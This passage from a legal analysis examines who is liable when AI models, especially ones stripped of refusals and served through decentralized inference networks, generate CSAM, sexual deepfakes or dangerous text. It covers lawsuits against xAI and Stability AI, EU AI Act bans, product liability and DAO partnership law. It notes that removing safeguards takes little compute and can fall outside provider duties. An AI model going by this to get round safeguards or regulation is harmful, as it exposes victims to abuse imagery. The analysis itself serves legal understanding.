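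The claims under Masha's Law treat xAI as the direct wrongdoer. The plaintiffs argue that the model creates the image, because the user writes a prompt but controls none of the steps that turn the prompt into one. If a court accepts this, the same reasoning could apply to a node operator, although the plaintiff would still have to prove knowledge. The plaintiffs also say that xAI licensed its model to app companies, often abroad, partly to shift liability onto them.

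The plaintiffs amended the complaint on July 14 to add two people, including a woman whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 images from one childhood photograph. She says xAI reported him to NCMEC but attached only the original photograph, left out his internet address and ignored investigators' requests for it. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) notes that, according to NCMEC, many companies send incomplete reports because the law does not require more.

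The Tennessee plaintiffs originally sued only xAI. In their amended complaint, they added Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion image models. They now say the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's tools. The change suggests that victims can struggle to find out which model made a picture.

Lieff Cabraser says that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM, and that it strengthened its safeguards in a later version, found that fewer people wanted it, and removed them from the next release. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong." Michigan Public cites a research paper that offers some outside evidence on the sequence of events. The paper found that the more restricted version was much less popular and that a more recent one produced a higher share of sexual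 images, but this does not establish why the company made the change.

The claim against Stability AI is the most relevant to decentralized networks because the plaintiffs do not need to show that the company ran the app or saw any prompts. If they win, a developer could owe damages for publishing weights that other people used to build a harmful service.

In July, xAI sued one of its own users, Terry Harwood, in federal court in Texas. It accuses him of breaking its terms by making CSAM with Grok, and wants him to cover the cost of any resulting claims against the company. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* found no sign that his victims had sued xAI, so it is unclear what he would have to pay for. Chutes's terms include a similar indemnity clause. A company can recover money under such a clause only if it can identify the user and the user can pay.

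In that case, xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests. Lieff Cabraser says NCMEC found that 90 percent of xAI's reports were of no use to the police, which could be true even if xAI's figures are accurate.

A separate lawsuit against xAI began in January and now has four plaintiffs, who say that Grok made sexual images of them. The company wanted to move the case to Texas because the terms of the social network X require users to sue there, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. Three of the plaintiffs had X accounts. KQED does not report that the fourth, whose father allegedly altered pictures of her, had one.

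On July 30, Judge P. Casey Pitts let the plaintiffs in a deepfake suit against xAI keep their names secret (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On September 28, he refused to pause the case or transfer it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

On November 23, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes. They accuse the company of misleading the public about Grok's safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). That accusation would be harder to make against a gateway operator that openly advertises a model with no restrictions.

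In London, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing the company behind Grok over sexualized images of her, for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company argues partly that nobody would mistake the images still online for real ones, and partly that it did not determine what users typed. Asato answers that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic detail and published the results from its own account. A gateway operator that passed prompts along unchanged and published nothing could make the second argument more convincingly.

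### Negligence and defective products

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused the injury, but need not show intent. Other companies' practices are evidence of what is reasonable, which is why the *Doe* complaint lists common safeguards at length, such as filtering training data, blocking certain prompts and checking each image before the user sees it. An operator of an unrestricted model can still check images with separate software, and failing to do even that would be hard to defend.

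Under product liability law in many US states, a business that sells a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, but American courts have had to decide case by case whether it is one.

The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Orlando, Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's lawyers, presents the ruling as holding that the language model is a product and that its output is not protected speech.

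In her ruling, Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed. On free speech, she said only that she was not prepared to decide at that stage that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Conway's distinction fits a claim over fake nude pictures fairly well, because the complaint is about what the software can do, but it fits a claim over bomb-making instructions badly, because the harm comes from the information itself. Conway also kept Google in the case because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help while knowing of the dangers. Companies that supply computing power or money to a gateway could face the same argument.

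Plaintiffs in many states must point to a safer alternative to show that a design is defective. For an altered model, the obvious candidate is the original version, which refused more requests. But strict product liability generally applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products, so it probably would not apply to an AI Horde volunteer. It is unclear whether it would apply to someone who posts altered weights for free.

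Causation is the hardest part when one person trained the model, another altered it and a third ran it. Each can argue that someone else's later act caused the harm. American courts ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and whether it was a foreseeable result. A later crime does not always end the first person's responsibility, especially if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless, as when someone leaves a loaded gun in a playground and another person fires it.

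On that reasoning, the person who removed a model's refusals has a weak defense, because misuse was easy to foresee. The original developer has a better one, since a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after it was sold. But some courts reject this defense if the alteration was foreseeable, and developers of open weights know that people remove safeguards. Their liability could therefore depend heavily on which rule a state follows.

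Plaintiffs also have to show that the model made a difference. This is easy with a fake picture, which would not exist without some model. It is much harder if a criminal used a model to write an ordinary scam letter or summarize a published software flaw, since the criminal might have managed without it.

### A gateway with three node operators

Suppose a man pays a gateway for 30 sexual images based on a photograph of his neighbor's ten-year-old daughter. The gateway promises that its models refuse no request. Its software divides the work equally among three node operators, who joined on different terms.

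| Participant | Knew | Did | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Exactly what he was ordering | Supplied the photograph and the prompts | Nothing |
| Gateway company | A child-protection hotline had reported his account a week earlier | Left the account open, chose the model and delivered the images | A fee per image |
| Paid miner | Nothing about the requests, which were encrypted | Ran the model the network assigned | Tokens |
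| Volunteer | That the model refuses nothing; could have read the prompts but did not | Chose to host this model | Nothing |
| Paid operator with readable logs | Had seen earlier requests for abuse images | Kept hosting the model | Tokens |
| Person who altered the model | That it could make such images, but nothing about this user | Removed the safeguards and published the weights | Nothing |

The user has committed the main offense, and the girl could sue him under Masha's Law for her actual losses or a fixed $150,000. The gateway company is the next most exposed to liability. After the hotline's warning, it knew what this customer was doing and kept delivering images to him for money. Encryption would not be a defense, because the warning concerned the account, which the company could have closed without reading a prompt. US providers must also report apparent CSAM once they know of it.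 Section 230 would not protect the company from a federal criminal charge.

The paid miner has the strongest defense, because federal CSAM offenses require knowledge, which the miner lacked. The operator with readable logs is at serious risk of conviction, because he knew what people were using his machine for and kept it running for pay. He could argue that he never saw these ten requests, but a jury might well find that he chose not to look.

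The volunteer's legal position depends on the country. In the United States, knowing what a model can do does not amount to knowing about a crime. In Germany, a prosecutor who followed the reasoning of Mojica-Hanke and colleagues could argue that someone who chooses to host an image model without safeguards has accepted the risk of CSAM. The volunteer might then face a greater criminal risk than the miner, despite earning nothing. The person who altered the model would also face much greater risk in Germany than in the United States, unless they had promoted the model for making abuse images.

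For a civil claim, the girl may also need to show who made which picture. The California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948) may offer a way around this. Two hunters had carelessly fired toward a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit him in the eye. The court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. But both hunters had been careless and both were in court, whereas here the miner may have done nothing careless and one or more of the operators may be anonymous. If the gateway company kept a record of which machine answered each request, that record may be the girl's only way of finding the operator who knew.

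## Which recent statutes reach these networks?

Most of the law a victim could use against an AI network is older than generative AI, but since 2025 legislators in Europe and the United States have also passed statutes about AI tools and the pictures people make with them. Each statute imposes duties on specific parties, such as a tool's supplier, its user or the website that hosts the result. A decentralized network divides these roles among strangers, so a statute may apply to only one participant.

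### The EU bans on sexual deepfakes and CSAM

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited a short list of practices since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment adopted in July 2026, added two more, which took effect on December 2, 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that make realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that make CSAM, including wholly synthetic material.

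Supplying a system that can make such material breaks the law only in two cases:

- **Intended purpose:** the provider means the system to generate the prohibited material.
- **Missing safeguards:** the prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, users can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

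Advertising matters in the first case because a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, promotional material and technical documents, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*, an annotated copy of the law. An app advertised as undressing people in photographs has an obvious purpose. The purpose of a gateway advertised only as never refusing is less clear, but a regulator could use the second case, which needs no proof of intent. In that respect, the second case is almost the reverse of the *Cox* rule in American copyright law.

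Recital 12, part of the amendment's explanatory preamble, lists measures that can count as safeguards, including refusal training, cleaning the training data, filtering prompts, checking outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. A gateway could therefore comply while offering an image model that refuses nothing, if separate software reliably catches the prohibited pictures. The measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a clause in the terms of use would not be enough.

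Encryption makes filtering harder because, if a gateway cannot read prompts or images, the filter has to run on the node operator's machine. Chutes could probably install one on its miners' machines if it offered an image model, but a network built like Petals has no central point for a filter.

The second ban has an exception where national law recognizes a right to make the material. The preamble mentions police work and testing whether a system complies with the ban. The first ban does not cover a good deal of sexual material, including pictures of people who do not exist, unrealistic drawings, and images whose subjects have consented. An unrestricted image model can therefore be used lawfully under the EU rules even if all its users want pornography, but its provider must keep identifiable people out of the pictures or obtain their consent.

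The bans apply more narrowly to deployers, the people who use a system under their own authority. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material. Someone who makes landscapes with a badly protected model does not break them, nor does someone who gets a prohibited picture by accident.

### Who is a provider and who is a deployer?

The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. A deployer is someone who uses a system under their authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Neither definition was written for decentralized networks, so some entries below give only the most likely reading.

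| Participant | Likely role | Effect of the bans |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway company | Provider of an AI system | Needs working safeguards, even if somebody else made the model |
| Person who altered the model | Provider if they supply a working system commercially; doubtful if they post weights as a hobby | Same duty as the gateway, if they are a provider |
| Original developer | Provider of the model, and of a system if it also supplies an app | Depends on how much alteration users need to make |
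| Paid node operator | Possibly a deployer, possibly only a supplier of computing power | Liable only for running the system in order to make prohibited material |
| Volunteer node operator | Probably neither | Little or none |
| Hobbyist using the model at home | Neither | None, but criminal law may apply |

The gateway company is the easiest to classify under the Act. It combines a model with an interface and offers the result under its own name, even if it did not train the model. The Act applies to anyone who supplies a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so it covers a Delaware company that serves customers in Europe.

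It is less clear how the Act applies to the person who altered the model. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a guide to the bans for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that someone who removes the safeguards from an open model has made a new system and is liable for it. That reading is sensible, but it has to rest on the ordinary definition of a provider, because the Act's explicit rule on taking over a provider's role, in Article 25, covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring.

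A hobbyist who posts altered weights has two arguments against that reading. First, the bans apply to AI systems, and the original preamble to the Act explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A folder of weights has no such components. Second, the Act defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free of charge. A hobbyist who sells early access to new versions would have trouble making the second argument.

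Releasing a system as open source is not a defense in itself, because the Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. But under Recital 12, when people get around a system's safeguards, the corrective measures the provider must take need only be reasonable for that system, considering release methods "such as open-source releases". A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it can take down the original files and fix the next version.

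Whether the original developer is responsible depends mainly on the words "significant technical modification". If stripping a model's safeguards is a significant modification, a developer who published a well-protected model is not responsible for what the stripped version does. If stripping them is too easy to count as significant, the developer could be responsible, because the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face make the alteration easy to foresee. The first reading seems better because changing a model's weights, unlike rewording a prompt, is a technical modification, and because the second reading would come close to banning open-weight image models.

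Observers disagree about which result they want. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German advocacy group, warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple research and leave the market to a few big companies. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the bans to cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. That count includes search results that may not have led to an actual picture. The team found manipulated images of eight members, all women, still online.

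Node operators face little risk from these bans. A Chutes miner does not choose the model or supply anything under their own name. Even if a regulator classed the miner as a deployer, it would have to show that the miner ran the machine to produce prohibited images, but a miner who cannot read the prompts is running it to earn tokens. The regulator would have a stronger case against a volunteer who deliberately hosted a nudification model, though the volunteer could reply that this was a personal, non-professional activity.

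The same exception covers a man who makes a fake nude picture of his neighbor at home. He is not a deployer, so the bans do not apply to him, but he may still be guilty of a crime. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires EU countries to criminalize publishing such pictures by June 2027, and CSAM is already illegal throughout the EU.

### Fines and the first enforcement steps

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A gateway company with an annual turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. The July amendment extended the lower-figure rule to the next size of company, the "small mid-cap", for lesser violations but not for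 prohibited practices.

Which authority handles a case depends on who made the model. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into very large platforms. Grok meets both descriptions. A gateway that serves another developer's open-weight model usually meets neither, so it falls to the national authorities. In Germany that is the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for the work, as Köver notes. Small networks will mostly deal with national offices, which vary in size, while the Commission's specialists concentrate on large companies.

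The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement under the Act. On the day the new bans took effect, the Commission first sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading. None of the four requests went to a company for running such an app. This approach makes sense if most users find the apps through app stores, as the Commission believes, but it would do less about a gateway that programmers reach through a programming interface.

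Victims can complain to the authorities or, according to the Commission, enforce the bans directly in court. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. Until it adopts a final version, developers have little official guidance on what counts as a significant technical modification.

### Text models and the one-third threshold

The new bans do not reach a model that produces only text. The first covers images, video, audio and "similar material", and the preamble explains realism in terms of a person's face, voice or body. A sexual story about a real person does not fit that description well. The second ban uses a 2011 directive's definition of CSAM, which covers visual depictions and live performances. Instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack are even less like the material either ban covers.

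An older part of Article 5, which can apply to text, prohibits systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm. This might cover a chatbot that talked a user into self-harm, but not a model that simply answers a question about explosives, because answering a question is not manipulation.

The Act instead addresses dangerous text mainly through its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models, including open-source ones, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

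These duties do not automatically pass to whoever strips out the safeguards. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the new provider's duties are limited to the modification.

A rough calculation shows how far away that threshold is. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Take a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

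- **Original training:** 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
- **One-third threshold:** 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
- **Extra training on 100 million tokens:** 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

The extra training uses one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. A bigger model would not change that ratio if the amounts of data stayed the same, because the extra training and the threshold both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. To become the provider, the person would have to train the model on about 5 trillion more tokens, which would take the resources of a well-funded laboratory.

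If somebody who downloads a model neither knows nor can estimate how much computing went into it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for one with systemic risk. The extra training in the example is about 1/7,000 of the lower figure.

The Commission set the threshold so high because thousands of businesses adapt open models to tasks such as answering customers' emails, and it would be absurd to treat each of them like the original developer. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects a model's safety. Making a model much more dangerous can take very little computing, far less than a company might use for a harmless change such as teaching it Finnish.

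The rules can therefore leave a gap for unrestricted text models. The original developer may have had to reduce the risk of misuse before release, but no longer controls the copies. The person who altered the model has no new duties, and a gateway that offers it is the provider of a system but usually not of the model. The gateway must still tell users that they are dealing with AI and add machine-readable marks to what the model generates. Systems already on the market in August had until December 2 to add the marks. A mark may help show that a picture is fake, but it need not identify the node that made it.

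### The EU Product Liability Directive

The AI Act is enforced mostly by regulators, so a victim in Europe who wants compensation may soon find the new Product Liability Directive more useful. EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet, and, as in many US states, the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

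The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exempts a hobbyist who posts altered weights for free, and probably AI Horde, whose volunteers are unpaid. A company that builds the same weights into a paid service is still liable as the service's manufacturer, including for defects in its components. A free service can also count as commercial if it collects personal data for business purposes.

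Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. The directive has no one-third threshold, so a company that strips a model's safeguards and sells the result could be liable even if it has no obligations under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Several provisions would help the victim of a fake nude picture. She can bring a claim even if she bought nothing. The company cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that the man who ordered the picture was also at fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Her lawyers would surely argue that the new bans in the AI Act are such rules.

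The main obstacle is that the directive provides compensation only for death, physical injury, medically recognized damage to mental health, and some losses of property or data. A woman who develops depression after the picture spreads through her workplace has a claim if a doctor confirms the diagnosis. She would have to rely on other national laws for humiliation and a damaged reputation.

It is again unclear whether the law covers text. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so the liability rules should not apply to the content of digital files. A company whose model gave dangerously wrong instructions could argue that its software worked properly and only the information was wrong. The victim would answer that the software's function is to generate that text. EU courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

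### The Take It Down Act

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU bans. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, instead makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person, including "digital forgeries", without consent. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

The second half of the law applies to "covered platforms" and took effect on May 19, 2026. A platform must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, even against non-profits. The UK has also enacted a 48-hour rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline, as Shultz and colleagues point out.

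A website, app or online service is a covered platform if it serves the public and either mainly provides a forum for user content or publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The definition excludes email and internet access.

Most inference networks are not covered. A gateway that sends a picture only to the person who ordered it is hardly a forum. One that specialized in nudification might meet the second test, but the removal duty would achieve little, because the picture may no longer be on its servers by the time the victim learns of it. A gateway with a public gallery where users post their results would be covered and would have pictures to remove.

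Model libraries host a lot of user material, so they may well be covered platforms. But the removal duty applies to images, not models, so a woman could use the procedure to have a fake picture removed from a model's description page, but not to have the model that made it taken down.

### Minnesota's law on nudification tools

Minnesota tried to regulate the tools with a ban on nudification technology, which its legislature passed by 197 votes to one (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). According to MPR News (2026), the law prohibits using, advertising and disseminating the technology, lets the people depicted sue, and allows a penalty of $500,000 for each unlawful use. The penalty for one picture could therefore exceed the maximum AI Act fine for the gateway company with a €2 million turnover.

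The law has an exception for cases that require technical or artistic skill, which might cover somebody who has to install and configure a model at home but would not cover a gateway where customers upload a photograph and press a button. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the court case, describes the banned technology as adding a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original image. If that is the test, a picture generated from a written description alone might fall outside the law, because there is no original image.

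xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Part of its complaint, as Fortune (2026) reports, is that the definition of "intimate part" is so broad that it covers parts of the body people routinely show in public. The EU's drafters tried to avoid this problem by listing the parts they meant.

On September 4, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it did not fear irreparable harm. He left the constitutional question open.

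*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had by then already changed Grok in Minnesota. A single state had altered a very large company's product within weeks. xAI has customers and a reputation in Minnesota, but an anonymous node operator has neither, and the operator of a small gateway might never hear of the law.

On October 2, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked Minnesota's nudification law, which the state had been able to enforce for about two months (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026; CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). If xAI wins its lawsuit, other states will find it harder to ban nudification tools and will probably go back to punishing the people who make or share the pictures.

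### The UK offenses

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 also targets tools, but through criminal law. It makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. A separate offense covers tools made to create fake intimate images. Many sections of a British act take effect only when ministers set a date, so a prosecutor would have to check that an offense was in force when the defendant acted.

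The possession offense could reach people whom the EU bans miss. Anyone who keeps a model trained to make abuse images, even a hobbyist, can be guilty before generating any. The offense could also apply to node operators, because it concerns the model on their machine and not the requests they receive. A volunteer who knowingly hosts such a model could not use the encryption of every prompt as a defense. A miner whose machine received the model automatically, inside hardware the miner cannot inspect, would have a much better defense.

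These offenses depend on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. A general image model that has lost its safeguards can produce abuse images, but so can many other models, and its maker may have intended another use. A prosecutor would need further evidence of purpose, such as training data, advertising or messages to users. The EU's second case, missing safeguards, was written for this kind of model, but it applies only to the provider.

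## Who answers when no company runs the network?

People have already tried to sue cryptocurrency projects that no company owns. Many of these projects consist of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that move money automatically when a user sends the right instruction. The people who hold a project's tokens often govern it through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), where more tokens mean more votes. American judges have mostly rejected the defense that a DAO is only software and so there is nobody to sue.

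### How token holders can become partners

Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, whether or not they mean to. Two friends who run a food truck without any paperwork are partners, and each can be held liable for all of the business's debts. They can avoid this by registering a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners normally risk only what they invested.

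In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California applied this rule to a DAO. bZx let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. bZeroX LLC ran it until August 2021, when the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a DAO. That November, a hacker tricked one of the developers into exposing the keys that controlled some of the software, and allegedly took about $55 million. Nineteen users who had together lost about $1.7 million sued the DAO, the founders and several companies for negligence.

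Judge Larry Burns held in March 2023 that the token holders could plausibly be partners. They could vote on how to run the business and, according to Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*, to divide the treasury among themselves. Some defendants called this a "radical expansion" of the law. Burns answered that the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC or similar entity. Frankel (2023) pointed out in *Crypto collective token holders must face users' claims under California law* that on this reasoning anyone entitled to vote in 2021 could be liable for the hack.

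A second California judge, Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, took a narrower view of who can be held liable in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency, earns rewards with it and keeps 5 percent of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens, sold them at a loss and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. A company called Dolphin CL argued in court that Lido was autonomous software. Chhabria rejected that argument, pointing out that Lido had hired more than 70 employees.

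Samuels also sued four investment firms as partners. Chhabria kept three of them in the case because they had allegedly taken part in running Lido or said they would. One of the three, Andreessen Horowitz, had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would be a "governance participant". Chhabria dismissed the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint showed only that it had bought tokens. He did not think that every token holder automatically becomes a partner, since many hold too little to have a meaningful say, but he left open whether later evidence might widen the group of partners.

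Both rulings came before any trial, so neither establishes who the partners really were.

### One small holder and a $10 million judgment

Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can collect an entire debt from any one of them. Suppose a DAO runs an inference network for profit, and victims of its image model win a $10 million judgment against the partnership and the partners they have named. The treasury is empty. A programmer in California owns 0.1 percent of the tokens, and she is a partner because she writes proposals and helps decide votes. An investment fund owns 4.9 percent. Nobody can identify the holders of the other 95 percent.

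- **Her share by tokens:** 0.1 percent of $10 million is $10,000.
- **What the victims can demand from her:** $10 million.
- **If the fund repays her only its own share:** she gets back $490,000 and has still lost $9.51 million.
- **If a court divides the missing shares between her and the fund in proportion to their tokens:** she holds one fiftieth of what the two own together, so she bears $200,000, twenty times her share.

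The victims would go after the fund first because it has money. Samuels likewise sued investment firms rather than other small holders. The programmer is most at risk if the fund turns out not to be a partner or cannot pay. If she had bought the tokens but never taken part, Chhabria's reasoning would probably protect her, but Burns's might not.

A DAO can limit its members' liability by registering in a state whose law allows it. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* lists Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming as states that had passed such laws by 2023. Registration also gives victims a legal entity to sue, though that entity may own very little.

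The partnership theory fits some AI networks poorly. Holders of Bittensor's token cannot vote on the blockchain, so most of them resemble Robot Ventures more than Andreessen Horowitz. The Opentensor Foundation, whose keys authorize changes to the protocol, is a more natural defendant. AI Horde's volunteers are not running a business for profit, so they are probably not partners.

Where partnership theory applies, it can make people liable who would not be under the other rules. A partner is liable for the partnership's debts even without knowing about the wrongdoing. A fund that votes on an inference DAO's budget could therefore owe damages for a picture it never knew about, while the miner whose machine made the picture might owe nothing because the prompt was encrypted. The victim would still have to show that the partnership itself did something unlawful.

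### Serving court papers through a chat box

A lawsuit cannot normally proceed until the plaintiff has formally delivered the court papers to the defendant, a step called service. Ooki DAO, formerly bZx DAO, had no postal address when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, accused it in September 2022 of running an illegal trading platform. The agency put the papers into the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved this method in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*.

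Four outside groups objected, including Andreessen Horowitz and the DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for decentralized finance. They argued that suing a DAO made as much sense as suing the internet, and that the CFTC could have found individual members to serve. Judge Orrick seems to have hesitated on the second point. Willkie's *CFTC brings first of its kind lawsuit against a decentralized autonomous organization* (2023) describes a December 13 order that the agency should serve at least one token holder. A week later he ruled that service through the chat box and forum had been enough. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) quotes him calling the extra step "belt-and-suspenders".

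Orrick relied on discussion of the lawsuit in the DAO's own channels, which showed that its members knew of it. He rejected the comparison with the internet because the token holders controlled the administrator keys that the company had used before them. The keys let them change the code, suspend trading and direct users' money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) adds that he treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people who share a lawful purpose and a name. That category does not require a profit motive, so a volunteer network might fit it even though its members are not partners.

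Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, and Judge Orrick entered a default judgment against it in June 2023. The *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, the statutory $214,514 for each of three violations. It also banned the DAO from further violations and ordered its website shut. Orrick wrote that shutting the site "may be the only way" to give the ban any effect. According to the CFTC (2023), the order covers third parties that host the site or register its domain name.

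The DAO never contested the facts, so the ruling is weaker authority than a ruling after a trial. But the method of service would be easy to copy. If an AI network's operators coordinate on a public forum or chat server, a plaintiff could serve court papers there.

### Sanctions against software that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Transfers on the Ethereum blockchain are public, so anyone can follow money from one address to the next. A Tornado Cash user deposits coins into a smart contract that pools them with other people's, then withdraws the same amount to a new address. Observers can see both transactions but cannot easily connect them. Most users reached the contracts through a website, and many paid a third party called a relayer to submit the withdrawal for them. Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov launched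 the service in 2019.

In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using it. Willkie (2025) reports that investigators blamed it for laundering more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. But a Dutch court put the total at over $2 billion, and American prosecutors put it at over $1 billion. The sanctions reduced the service's use but did not end it.

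Six users challenged the sanctions on Tornado Cash in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. A 1977 emergency powers statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In 2020, more than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure that made Tornado Cash's main smart contracts permanently unalterable. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in November 2024 that these contracts were not property, because nobody could own or control them or keep others from using them. The judges left it to Congress to update the statute. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025 (Crypto Valley Journal, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, 2026).

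The ruling would protect little of an AI network. Published weights resemble the contracts in that nobody can recall the copies. But a model does nothing until somebody runs it on a machine, and that machine is ordinary property, as are a gateway's bank account and domain name. The people who hold the keys to Bittensor's protocol can also change it, and could use those keys to stop payments.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

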